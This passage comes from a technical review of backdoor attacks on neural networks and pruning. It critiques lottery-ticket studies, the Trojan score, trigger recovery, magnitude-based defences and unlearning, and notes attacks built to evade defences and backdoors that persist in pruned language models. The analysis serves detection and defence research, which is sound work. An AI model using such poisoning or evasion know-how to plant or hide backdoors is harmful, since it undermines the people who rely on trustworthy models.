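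A low similarity between the clean and poisoned masks doesn't show that the content of the poisoned images mattered. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared tickets from the same initial weights without fixing the other sources of randomness in training. The masks overlapped only as much as randomly chosen masks would. Fixing the randomness increased the overlap. If random variation in training can turn one mask into an unrelated one, replacing 5% of the images could do the same, whatever the replacements contain.

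Early masks may be especially unstable. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) found that masks taken after one epoch differed from masks taken after 30, because the ranking of the weights had not yet settled. Haoran You and colleagues saw channel masks change quickly for about ten epochs, then more slowly, and hardly at all after about 80. An early-bird search can also stop at different epochs on clean and poisoned data, in which case some of the difference between the masks would come from the stopping time.

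A fairer baseline would keep the seeds fixed and alter the same 2,500 images without planting a backdoor, for example by adding the patch but leaving the labels unchanged. A second control could give those images wrong labels without the patch. If either change lowered the similarity to 58%, the poisoned mask would not be unusual.

### Ten clients and a defence based on masks

In another comparison, Yin and colleagues used ten clients whose clean data differed, so two honest clients no longer had identical masks by construction. The test is then whether a poisoned client's mask is further from the honest masks than those masks are from one another.

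They propose using these similarities to find poisoned clients, as part of a defence that also includes fine-tuning. This could work even if the mask carries no backdoor, as long as poisoning changes the mask in a way the server can recognise.

Deciding which masks count as unusual is difficult. Yin and colleagues left non-IID data, where clients' data come from different distributions, to future work, but real devices usually hold such data. An honest client who mostly photographs boats may produce an unusual mask, and the server would have to distinguish this client from one that added patches to 5% of its images. Honest devices also process their data in different orders. If that alone moves masks towards chance agreement, as it did in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, honest masks would differ too much from each other for the poisoned one to stand out. Channel masks could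 be more stable than masks over individual weights, but this would have to be measured with realistic clients.

An attacker who knows about the defence can easily get around it by having the malicious client find its mask on clean images and use poisoned images only for retraining. The mask is then one that an honest client could have produced. The attack depends on whether the ticket can still learn the backdoor, which is the top right cell of the grid. The three-weight classifier could not, because the clean mask had removed its only connection to the trigger. A VGG16 with over a million weights left is much less likely to be limited in this way.

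### How much a mask can carry

The missing experiment would be more interesting if masks normally retained much information about the data that produced them. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this for ordinary accuracy and found surprisingly little such information.

Su and colleagues first corrupted the data used to find the mask. They gave each image a random label and its own random pixel order, so a network could learn nothing about the real classes from the data. They then reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained the tickets on the real CIFAR-10. For both ResNet32 and VGG19, these tickets performed as well as tickets whose masks came from real data.

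The next test used masks from real data, with the entries randomly rearranged within each layer. This preserved the number of weights in each layer but destroyed the pattern of connections. Accuracy didn't drop. Two pruning-at-initialization methods, SNIP and GraSP, gave the same result in both tests.

The number of weights left in each layer did matter. Su and colleagues used a simple formula that keeps a larger share of the weights in early layers than in late ones, then chose the individual weights at random. These "random tickets" matched the lottery tickets. On VGG19 with 98% of the weights removed, they reached 92.45% accuracy. Random masks that removed the same share of every layer reached 86.31%, and one-shot lottery tickets fell to 10%, because magnitude pruning can remove nearly all of a layer at that sparsity.

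Tickets with trained weights behaved differently. Su and colleagues examined learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights. The results for ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Clean accuracy, % | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, weights reset to initialization | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random ticket | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
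| The same, surviving weights shuffled within each layer | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |
| The same, pruning step used half the data | 93.01 | 92.03 | 89.95 |

Keeping the trained weights adds about 1.5 to 2 points over a full reset. Shuffling those weights within each layer, with the mask unchanged, removes the whole advantage. Using only half the data in the pruning step removes about half to three quarters of the advantage. So information from the training data passes into these tickets, and most of it seems to need the weights. Early-bird tickets also keep trained weights by default, so they are more plausibly able to inherit a backdoor through the weights than through the mask.

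The same distinction explains an apparent disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, who found that rearranging a mask within its layers did reduce accuracy. Su and colleagues point out that Morcos's group rewound the weights to a slightly trained state, not to initialization.

Su and colleagues repeated the tests using iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) with a full reset, and the tickets again showed little dependence on their masks. VGG19 was a partial exception, where corrupted pruning data did cause a gap in accuracy.

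Clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to backdoors, however. Retraining on clean photographs can restore accuracy lost to a bad mask but may leave the network's response to the patch unchanged, as it did in the three-weight classifier. A mask could in principle raise ASR by a few points without affecting accuracy. The pruning also differed, with Su and colleagues removing 90 to 98% of individual weights and Yin and colleagues removing 30 to 70% of channels.

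For channel pruning, a symmetry argument gives a stronger limit. In a plain network such as VGG16, the channels within a layer are interchangeable before training because their weights come from the same random distribution. Pruning some channels and then drawing new weights therefore produces a narrower random network. This network keeps only the layer widths from the mask, which are 13 numbers for VGG16's convolutional part. Those widths might make a backdoor easier or harder to learn later, but nothing in clean retraining connects such a network to the attacker's patch. A ResNet18 mask can preserve slightly more information, because shortcut connections tie particular channels in different layers together.

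The argument no longer holds if the surviving channels are reset to their original initial weights, because the mask then selects particular random filters. Such selection can be powerful, as Zhou and colleagues showed by building a working classifier from an untrained network by masking alone. But they searched for masks that do this, whereas magnitude pruning keeps large weights, so any information about a trigger would be a by-product.

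How much the original weights matter also depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, trained ResNet-20 tickets with their original initial weights and with new ones, using the same mask. At a learning rate of 0.005, the original weights gave 87.4% accuracy and the new ones 82.9%. At 0.1, the difference nearly disappeared. Haoran You and colleagues used an initial rate of 0.1 for their early-bird tickets and found that large rates helped good tickets appear sooner. At such rates, how well a mask matches its initial weights probably matters little.

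### Later tests of masks

More recent work has found that the individual entries of a mask sometimes matter. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the shuffling tests on Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For ResNet18 and VGG11, shuffling the mask within layers or drawing new weights gave about the same accuracy as the original ticket, in line with Su and colleagues. ViT-tiny, a small transformer, showed the largest accuracy gap between the original ticket and the altered versions. The case against mask inheritance is therefore stronger for convolutional image networks than for transformers, the architecture most language models use.

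Some of a mask's information is specific to the network where it was found. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) moved masks to networks with different initial weights. At 90% sparsity and with rewinding to epoch 5, the original ticket reached 95.53% and the transferred mask 93.96%. Reordering the mask to match corresponding units in the new network raised this to 94.64%. Part of the loss had come from applying the mask's entries to the wrong units, which suggests that the entries held usable information. A test of whether masks inherit backdoors should therefore align the mask with any new initial weights first.

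*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* examined a very small network after pruning but before retraining. Many of the initial weight patterns in tickets found with a second-order pruning method already matched their final form or differed from it by one sign. This was clearest in tickets rewound to an early point in training. If a trigger detector were among those patterns, retraining would begin close to a working backdoor, though clean data might move the weights away from it.

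*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample to the random-ticket result. Its method searches for a good mask directly instead of ranking weights by size. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-20 masks comfortably beat versions shuffled within each layer, even when the search ran on untrained weights. The proportion of weights kept in each layer was similar to that of other methods, so the advantage apparently came from which weights the search selected. Mask inheritance would be much more likely to appear after a search like this on poisoned data, followed by a full reset and clean retraining, than with an early-bird ticket.

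## Iterative magnitude pruning to extreme sparsity

Yin and colleagues kept at least 30% of their networks' channels. Chen and colleagues pruned much further, until a backdoored ResNet-20 had about one weight in 2,000 left. It then classified ordinary photographs barely better than chance, but still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.49%. They call such a network a winning Trojan ticket. Its remaining weights were trained on poisoned images, which can explain the backdoor even if the mask contributes nothing.

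### From 270,000 weights to about 137

The standard attack in these experiments poisons 1% of the training set, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. It pastes a 5×5-pixel greyscale or RGB patch at a fixed position in each poisoned image and changes the label to the attacker's target class.

Chen and colleagues then ran IMP on the poisoned data, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and rewinding the others to their values at epoch 3. They did not rewind the weights after the last round, so the network they tested kept its trained values.

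The winning Trojan ticket has a sparsity of about 99.95%. The number of rounds n needed to reach it follows from

0.8ⁿ = 0.0005, so n = ln 0.0005 / ln 0.8 ≈ 34.

The usual ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights. After 34 rounds, about 137 of them (0.0507%) remain. A filter in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so 137 weights would fill only about five of these filters.

A network this sparse can still respond to its input because a ResNet has shortcuts, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. In the usual CIFAR version the shortcuts have no weights, so pruning can't remove them. A feature computed in the first layer can therefore reach the final classifier even if every layer in between has lost all its weights. Pruning also normally leaves the normalization parameters in place, which rescale and shift each channel. The standard ResNet-20 has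 1,376 of these, ten times the number of surviving weights, and they are also trained on the poisoned images.

### ASR falls, then jumps

Pruning to below 90% sparsity preserves both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. At higher sparsity, clean accuracy drops much faster than ASR. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoor features are "significantly more stable" under pruning than ordinary features.

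That comparison is between a hard task and an easy one, since telling ten kinds of object apart takes many features and the backdoor only requires detecting one fixed patch. A pruned network might recognize a harmless patch with its own class equally well. Without that control, the result could reflect how pruning affects simple features in general and have little to do with backdoors.

As sparsity rises further, the attack success rate (ASR) also falls to a low level. Then, at a certain sparsity, it surges while clean accuracy stays near chance. In the RGB experiment on ResNet-20, ASR was 94.49% when clean accuracy was 11.38%.

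The original backdoor's survival can't by itself explain the surge. Pruning alone might bring a backdoor back, for example by removing a weight that opposed it. But IMP also retrains the network on the 500 patched images in every round, so each round is a new chance to learn the backdoor. The ticket may therefore contain a backdoor that it learned in the last round and that uses different weights from the one in the original network.

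### The Trojan score

Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they need another way to find the right sparsity. Chen and colleagues use a Trojan score, which they calculate at each sparsity level as follows:

1. Take the pruned network, φ, with its trained weights.
2. Copy it and fine-tune the copy for ten steps on the poisoned data, keeping the same mask. Call the result φ₁₀.
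3. Mix the two networks weight by weight, using αφ + (1 − α)φ₁₀ for values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of every mixture.
4. Take the highest error on this line and subtract the average error of the two ends.

In symbols, where E is the error,

S = maxₐ E(αφ + (1 − α)φ₁₀) − ½[E(φ) + E(φ₁₀)],

with the maximum taken over α. The winning Trojan ticket should be at the sparsity where S peaks.

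Frankle and colleagues used the same kind of error barrier in 2019 to test whether two trained networks had settled in the same region of solutions. The networks are connected if the error stays low along the whole line between them, and separated by a barrier if it rises in the middle.

However, this formula can give a high score even when there is no barrier. Suppose the pruned network has an error of 89%, ten steps of fine-tuning reduce it to 69%, and the error falls steadily along the line between the two networks. The highest error is 89% and the average of the two ends is 79%, so the score is 10 points. The score is always at least half the difference in error between the two ends, so a peak may only mark the sparsity at which a little fine-tuning helps most.

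Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that winning Trojan tickets usually lie in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. They connect this with a gap in performance before and after fine-tuning, which they describe as the basis of the detection method. That explanation isn't specific to backdoors, so any damaged network that recovers quickly could have a high score.

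The method does not depend on exactly ten steps. Across ten repeated runs, seven or more steps were enough to find the ticket.

### Recovering the trigger

In practice, a defender can use the ticket to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. Chen and colleagues did this with Neural Cleanse, an existing method that runs gradient descent for each class to find the smallest pattern that makes the network classify images as that class. If the pattern for one class is unusually small, that class is probably the attacker's target. Chen and colleagues started from 100 images of random noise, so the defender needs no clean photographs.

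The pattern's size is the sum of a soft mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The real patch's size is 25. To test a recovered pattern, Chen and colleagues cut it down to 25 pixels, pasted it on test images and measured the ASR. The table compares patterns recovered from the dense network and from the ticket on CIFAR-10.

| Network and trigger | ASR, pattern from dense network | ASR, pattern from ticket | Size of ticket's pattern |
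|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, RGB, upper right | 48.0% | 99.6% | 29.8 |
| ResNet-20, RGB, bottom left | 10.5% | 86.7% | 79.3 |
| ResNet-20, grey-scale | 71.4% | 91.2% | 68.0 |
| ResNet-20, clean-label | 9.6% | 99.8% | 14.0 |
| VGG-16, RGB | 33.6% | 100.0% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-18, RGB | 13.0% | 81.8% | 10.55 |

Moderately sparse tickets, which kept both high clean accuracy and high ASR, did not help Neural Cleanse find the trigger. For the RGB trigger in the upper right, the pattern recovered from such a ticket pointed to the wrong class and had an ASR of 8.6%. Removing ordinary features may therefore make the trigger easier to find, since Neural Cleanse can exploit any feature that pushes an image towards a class.

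The method also worked on larger images. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, the pattern from the dense ResNet-18 indicated the wrong target class, while the ticket's pattern indicated the right one and had an ASR of 98.7%. But when Chen and colleagues specified the target class before the search, the dense network yielded a pattern with an ASR of 97.7%, so the ticket mainly helped to identify the class.

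### Where the method fails

Removing 10% or 20% of the weights per round produced a winning Trojan ticket, but removing 40% did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the backdoor.

Sparsity itself is an unlikely cause of that failure. Fifteen rounds at 40% leave 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.047% of the weights, almost the same share as 34 rounds at 20%, so two networks can have nearly equal sparsity and very different ASRs depending on how they were pruned. The suggested explanation also conflicts with another result, because one-shot magnitude pruning produced winning Trojan tickets even though its single cut is far more abrupt than removing 40% at a time.

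The difference might come from retraining, since 15 rounds give the network fewer chances than 34 to relearn the backdoor with its remaining weights. It might also be ordinary variation between runs, because the surge occurs at such extreme sparsity that a few weights could matter. Repeating each pruning rate with several random seeds would help separate these explanations.

The Trojan score also gave a false peak in two of ten runs on clean data. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the false-peak rate extends from about 3% to 56%. A false peak won't necessarily lead the defender to conclude that a clean network is backdoored, because the defender still has to find an unusually small trigger.

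Chen and colleagues tested that second stage on a clean CIFAR-10 training set. The patterns recovered from the ticket ranged in size from 240 to 476 across the ten classes, with a median of 302. The usual outlier measure divides a value's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, and Neural Cleanse flags a class when the result exceeds 2. The median absolute deviation here is 52.5, so the smallest pattern scores (302 − 240)/(1.4826 × 52.5) ≈ 0.8, well below the threshold.

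The score missed the right ticket in three of ten runs with clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct. In this version, the attacker adds adversarial noise to every image of the target class to obscure the object, then pastes on the patch. Another attack, WaNet, warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. Trigger recovery worked on WaNet only after Chen and colleagues turned off the random noise it normally adds during training. With the noise, recovery failed for both the dense network and the ticket.

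### A backdoor, or a default class?

An ASR of 94.49% with near-chance clean accuracy could also mean that the pruned network assigns nearly every image to the attacker's class, with or without the patch.

To see how well this fits the reported measures, suppose the target is "truck" and compare two simple classifiers. One always predicts "truck". The other predicts "truck" if it detects the patch and "frog" otherwise. The attacker has patched 500 training images, 50 chosen at random from each class, so 4,950 images of each class remain unpatched.

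| | Always "truck" | "Truck" with the patch, "frog" without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the poisoned training set | 4,950 + 500 = 5,450 | 4,950 + 500 = 5,450 |
| Clean test accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| ASR | 100% | 100% |
| Unpatched images of other classes called "truck" | 100% | 0% |

Only the rate in the last row distinguishes the collapsed classifier from the backdoored one, and Chen and colleagues do not report that rate in their text or tables.

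The ticket's published clean accuracy of 11.38% doesn't determine how often it calls images from other classes "truck", because any rate from 0 to 98.5% is possible. That accuracy means 1,138 correct answers on 10,000 test images. Even if all 1,000 trucks are among them, at least 138 images from other classes must also be correct, so the ticket calls at most 8,862 of the 9,000 non-truck images "truck", or 98.5%. It could also call none of them "truck" and get all 1,138 correct answers from the other nine classes.

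The reported figures are even consistent with a patch that has no effect. If the ticket called 94.49% of the images in every class "truck", patched or not, it would get about 945 trucks right and give about 496 images from other classes a label other than "truck". If 193 of those labels were correct, its clean accuracy would be 11.38%.

Poisoning also makes a collapse towards the attacker's class more likely. The relabelling gives "truck" 5,450 training images and leaves every other class with 4,950. A network that can no longer use its input does best by always choosing the most common label, which is now the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, where each class starts with 500 images, 1% poisoning roughly doubles the number of images in the target class.

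A collapse could also produce the sudden surge in ASR. A badly damaged network might label almost every image "frog" at one sparsity and "truck" at the next. If "truck" were the backdoor's target class, ASR would jump from near zero to near 100% while clean accuracy stayed at about 10%.

Trigger recovery provides the best evidence against this explanation. If the ticket already classified almost every image as "truck", the smallest pattern needed to produce that label would have a size near zero. The pattern recovered for the RGB trigger had a size of 29.8, close to the true patch's 25. That recovery started from noise images, which might behave differently from photographs, but the size was similar, at 28.3, when Chen and colleagues started from ten clean images, and it was 40.4 with 100. A complete collapse is therefore unlikely in that experiment.

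It doesn't rule out a partial one. If the ticket called 80% of unpatched images "truck", Neural Cleanse would still need a pattern to move the other 20%. The search also stops early to save time, which could leave a pattern larger than necessary. The evidence is weaker for ResNet-18, where the pattern's size was only 10.55.

The ASR of the recovered pattern is harder to interpret. A high ASR is convincing evidence that the pattern resembles the real trigger if it is measured on a network that classifies clean images properly, such as the dense network. A collapsed ticket would have a high ASR with any pattern, so a score of 99.6% on the ticket itself would not show this resemblance.

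The clean-data test partly addresses this objection. If extreme pruning always made a network collapse to one class, one of the ten classes should have needed almost no pattern, but the smallest pattern had a size of 240. But a clean dataset has classes of equal size, so it lacks the imbalance that poisoning creates. A closer control would change the same 500 labels to "truck" without adding the patch, then prune the network in the same way.

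The clean-label attack removes the class imbalance without an extra control, because all ten classes keep 5,000 images. Every training image of the target class has the patch. Always choosing the target class gets 10% of this training set right, while detecting the patch and otherwise guessing one other class gets 20%, so even a tiny network can gain accuracy by learning the patch. The ticket's pattern had an ASR of 99.8% in this setting, which fits a real backdoor better than a collapse to the target class. However, the attack patches a tenth of the training set, which is much heavier than 1% poisoning.

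The simplest way to settle the question is to run unpatched test images through the tickets and count how many are classified as the target class. Chen and colleagues released their pruning code and a trained ResNet-20 for the RGB trigger, so another group could do this without designing a new experiment.

### Large weights and backdoors

If the ticket contains a real backdoor, magnitude pruning must have kept the weights that encode it. One possible reason, from the three-weight example, is that a faint trigger needs a large weight. Work on trained networks suggests another.

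Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, examined the filters of backdoored ResNet18 networks. A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They removed each filter in turn and measured two changes:

- how much the loss rose on clean images with their correct labels
- how much the loss rose on triggered images with the attacker's label

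The first change measures a filter's importance to ordinary classification, and the second measures its importance to the backdoor. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters that were equally important to ordinary classification.

Their explanation is that weight decay should shrink any filter that does little for clean accuracy. If such a filter is still large, something else must be keeping it large, and in a poisoned network that can be the trigger. Some filters contribute to both clean accuracy and the backdoor, so removing them increases both losses.

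This can lead magnitude pruning to favour backdoor filters more than their clean importance would justify. They aren't necessarily the largest filters in the network, because the comparison is between filters of equal clean importance. An important clean filter could have a larger norm than any backdoor filter, and would then outlast them all if pruning ranked whole filters by norm.

IMP also ranks individual weights, and a filter's norm is a poor guide to their magnitudes. In the last layers of ResNet-20, a filter has 64 × 9 = 576 weights. If its norm is 2 and all the weights have equal magnitude, each is 2/√576 ≈ 0.083. Another filter with a norm of 1 might have a single weight of 0.9. IMP would keep that weight and could remove the first filter entirely. So the 2024 result makes it more plausible that a backdoor survives at 99.95% sparsity, but it isn't enough to predict whether one will.

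Li and colleagues based a defence on their observation. It removes about 30 filters that have large norms but little importance on clean data. The defence's results suggest that the backdoor stands out less at low poisoning rates.

| Patched images in CIFAR-10 | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100.00% → 0.39% | 92.60% → 92.15% |
| 500 | 98.93% → 3.26% | 92.47% → 88.29% |
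| 250 | 99.05% → 10.40% | 92.35% → 85.76% |

With 2,500 patched images, the defence removes almost all of the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point. With 500, the number used in Chen's experiments, it lowers clean accuracy by about four points. The scatter plots behind the magnitude result probably come from networks trained on 10% poisoned data, the default in Li's experiments, so the link may be weaker at 1%.

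Attackers who control training can weaken the link further. Li and colleagues found that two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, may produce backdoor filters with small magnitudes. Their defence left an ASR of 20.40% for DFST and 9.72% for LIRA, compared with 0.47% for an ordinary patch at the same poisoning rate. Magnitude pruning might remove those small filters early, so ordinary compression might remove such backdoors more easily, even though they are harder to find with this defence.

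A backdoor also has to be compact to fit into 137 weights. Seddik and Seddik's theory suggests it can be, because the best direction for their model's learned feature is the trigger itself, adjusted for natural variation in the data. A 5×5 colour patch covers 75 input values, so the ideal detector would need only 75 nonzero weights if the pixels varied independently. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, which would probably add some weights around the patch's edge.

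Under the same theory, poisoning changes clean accuracy only by a term proportional to the square of the poisoned share. A compact detector can therefore coexist with the ordinary classifier and barely affect it. But this result is about dense training, and it does not guarantee that magnitude pruning will remove the ordinary classifier before the detector.

### Language models do not follow one rule

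Evidence from language models is mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) starts from the opposite expectation to Chen and colleagues, that pruning might destroy a backdoor before it damages general abilities. It argues that general abilities are spread redundantly through a language model, whereas fine-tuning on a narrow set of poisoned examples may create a small, localized circuit.

The study compared five pruning strategies: removing attention heads, whole MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), the smallest weights across the model, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. It measured ASR and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity.

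In one comparison, unstructured pruning across the full model cut ASR to about 2%, while MMLU fell to about 0.30. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 0.25, so this model had lost most of its measured knowledge as well as the backdoor. *ToxScreen* interprets the overall separation between the two measures as evidence that the backdoor degrades faster than general ability, the opposite of what happened in Chen's image networks.

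A sentiment backdoor, by contrast, persisted as the model degraded and in some cases became stronger. The study concludes that this backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general capability, so pruning has no small circuit to remove.

Collapse could also explain the rise in ASR here. A damaged language model might produce the attacker's sentiment on every prompt, with or without the trigger. As with the image tickets, measuring how often this happens on prompts without the trigger would show whether the model had collapsed.

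The two lines of work differ in sparsity and retraining as well as model type. *ToxScreen* stops at 90% sparsity, roughly where Chen's image networks still kept both their backdoor and their clean accuracy. IMP also retrains on poisoned data after every pruning step, so it can restore a backdoor that a single step would destroy. The language-model results therefore don't refute the winning Trojan ticket, but they count against a general rule that backdoors outlast ordinary abilities.

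### Do the weights or the mask carry the backdoor?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning lowered the ASR even though it changed only the values of the surviving weights, not the mask. The mask alone is therefore not enough to produce the backdoor, which also depends on the particular weight values. This is evidence against their inference that the sparse pattern of the winning Trojan ticket mostly encodes the backdoor.

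A small change may be enough to disrupt it. Ten steps with batches of 128 images would cover 1,280 images, and at 1% poisoning only about 13 of them would have the patch. Almost all of the training signal would come from clean images, and the network has few weights for both the clean task and the backdoor. This sensitivity would be consistent with a sharp minimum, where even a slight move can undo what the network had learned. It would also be consistent with a collapse, since a few steps could change which class the network prefers.

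The pattern of connections could still matter, even if it isn't enough on its own. Random masks produced no winning Trojan ticket, so it seems to make some difference which weights are kept. But a good mask may only leave a working path from the input to the output, or keep the weights that training has made large. Either would help a network hold a backdoor even if the mask contained no information about the patch.

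A direct test would hold the mask fixed and shuffle the surviving weight values within each layer, as Su and colleagues did for clean accuracy. A collapse in ASR would show that the backdoor depends on how those values are arranged. If the ASR stayed high, the experimenter would first have to check whether the network predicts the target class by default, even without the trigger, because shuffling might not affect the normalization parameters that favour that class.

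The result is convincing evidence of weight inheritance across one pruning step at most. If the ticket has a real backdoor, it is stored in the trained weights and normalization parameters. Those weights were pruned at most once after their last training run on poisoned data, and at a 20% pruning rate that step takes the network from about 171 weights to 137. The network was retrained after each of the 33 earlier steps and could have learned the patch again each time. IMP therefore doesn't show that a dense network's backdoor survives the removal of 99.95% of its weights.

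One-shot magnitude pruning could show that a sparse network inherits a backdoor through its weights, because it removes all the pruned weights in one step. The winning Trojan tickets that Chen and colleagues found this way would be direct evidence of such inheritance if the remaining weights kept their original trained values. If the network was trained on the poisoned data again after pruning, relearning the backdoor would explain the result just as well.

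Whether tickets inherit the backdoor through the mask remains untested, because all the IMP tickets belong in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two grid. Retraining them on clean data from the epoch 3 weights would not isolate the mask's effect either, because those weights were already trained on each patched image three times.

Resetting the weights fully to their random initial values would remove that exposure. This usually lowers a ResNet-20 ticket's accuracy, but the loss hardly matters when clean accuracy is already 11.38%. A bigger problem is that 137 weights may not train at all from a random start, in which case a low ASR would be weak evidence about the mask. Running the same test at about 90% sparsity, where both the backdoor and clean accuracy survive, would avoid this problem.

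## Pruning a backdoored classifier, then fine-tuning it on clean data

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned a backdoored classifier and then trained it on clean images only. The backdoor survived pruning, but the clean training weakened it, and did so more at 90% sparsity than in the dense network. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) can't show the effect of removing the poisoned images, because it trains on them again in every round.

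Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained network. The exact method is to discard the network and train a new one on the remaining data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this took Jia and colleagues about 43 minutes, while a short fine-tuning run took about two and a half minutes. Fine-tuning is only approximate, so they judged it by how closely the fine-tuned network matched a retrained one. When the goal is to remove a backdoor, the chosen examples are the poisoned ones.

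### Prune first, then unlearn

The main procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the poisoned images.
2. Prune it with one-shot magnitude pruning.
3. Fine-tune the surviving weights on the clean images.

Jia and colleagues chose one-shot pruning because it takes little compute and its mask depends less on the data to be forgotten than an IMP mask does. They fine-tuned for ten epochs by default. With 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned, ten epochs on the remaining 45,000 take about 1,760 training steps at a batch size of 256.

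A second version skips the pruning step and encourages sparsity during fine-tuning. It starts from the dense backdoored network and minimizes

L(θ) + γ‖θ‖₁,

where L is the loss on the clean images, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero by the same amount at each step. Like weight decay, it would eventually remove the leftover trigger weight in the three-weight classifier.

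The penalty also shrinks useful weights, so Jia and colleagues gradually reduced γ during fine-tuning. When they removed a random tenth of the training data, this schedule gave 91.26% test accuracy, compared with 87.30% for a constant γ and 94.42% for full retraining.

### Pruning kept the backdoor and clean training weakened it

*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* reports backdoor results at sparsities of 0, 75, 90, 95 and 99%, using a BadNets-style patch and a 10% poisoning rate. Before clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at every level and clean accuracy hardly changed. Since the networks still classified clean images well, this is a real backdoor rather than the collapse that may have occurred in Chen's most extreme tickets. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so about 110,000 remain at 99% sparsity, roughly 800 times as many as in the winning Trojan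 ticket.

A network with only 1% of its weights left could still hold the backdoor, but it's less clear that the backdoor survived through inherited weights. The appendix lists 182 training epochs and a rewind to epoch 8 among the pruning settings, and a network that loses 99% of its weights in one cut normally needs retraining to recover its accuracy. The sparse networks had therefore probably trained on the poisoned images again before their ASR was measured, in which case relearning could explain the 100%.

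Fine-tuning on clean images then lowered the ASR with little loss of clean accuracy. The version with the sparsity penalty was also effective at removing the backdoor. Jia and colleagues report the ASRs after fine-tuning only in a plot, so readers can see that the backdoor weakened but not exactly how much of it remained.

This also counts against mask inheritance, in which the mask carries the backdoor without any trained weights. Jia's networks started clean training with both a poisoned mask and poisoned weights, and the backdoor still weakened. A poisoned mask with fresh weights is unlikely to preserve it better.

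IMP masks might behave differently. In tests of ordinary unlearning, one-shot pruning and SynFlow made fine-tuning more effective, but IMP did not, and its results got worse as sparsity increased. Jia and colleagues attribute this to IMP's heavy dependence on the training set, which includes the data to be forgotten. But IMP also produced the most accurate networks, so its masks may just be better at fitting all the data. The backdoor experiment used one-shot pruning, so it doesn't show whether a lottery ticket found on poisoned images would be harder to clean.

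### The bound on unlearning error

Jia and colleagues motivate the method with a bound for another unlearning technique, gradient ascent. Suppose one training step used an example z. Gradient ascent tries to undo that step by adding z's gradient back to the weights. But the original step also moved the weights slightly, which changed the gradients at every later step, and adding back one gradient doesn't undo those indirect effects. The unlearning error e(m) is the distance that remains between these weights and the weights of a network retrained without z. For a network with mask m, the bound is

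e(m) = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖₂ · σ(m)).

- **η** is the learning rate. It appears squared because an indirect effect involves two steps, one that moves the weights and a later one whose gradient changes as a result.
- **t** is the number of training steps.
- **‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖₂** is how far the surviving weights moved during training. It is the square root of the sum of their squared changes.
- **σ(m)** is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, among the surviving weights. It measures how much a small change in those weights can alter the gradient.

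The O hides constant factors, and the derivation drops terms with higher powers of η.

Suppose a network has four weights, and training moved them by 4, 2, 2 and 1. The distance is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. If all four started near zero, the weight that moved by 4 is also the largest, so magnitude pruning to 75% sparsity keeps only that one. The distance falls to 4, and the bound falls by 20% if nothing else changes. A mask that kept one weight at random would have an average distance of 2.25, which is 55% less than the dense network's. Magnitude pruning shrinks the distance less than random pruning does on average because it tends to keep the weights that moved the most.

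Jia and colleagues conclude from the bound that the error falls as sparsity rises. This holds in the example because the mask doesn't change how far the surviving weight moves. If the pruned network retrains, that weight may have to compensate for the three pruned weights. If it moved by 6 instead of 4, the distance would be larger than in the dense network.

The bound applies to gradient ascent on a single data point, whereas the backdoor experiment removes the influence of 5,000 poisoned images by fine-tuning only on the other 45,000. The bound is therefore a reason to try sparsity, but it doesn't prove that sparsity helps fine-tuning remove a backdoor. Closeness in weight space doesn't guarantee a low ASR either. In the three-weight classifier, a trigger of strength c = 10 still works every time if the leftover trigger weight is just 0.11.

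### What sparsity adds to fine-tuning

The relevant comparison is with a dense network fine-tuned on the same clean images. Jia and colleagues report that the defence became more effective once sparsity reached 90%. In a talk on this work, *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, Liu (2023) called fine-tuning alone ineffective at erasing the influence of training data.

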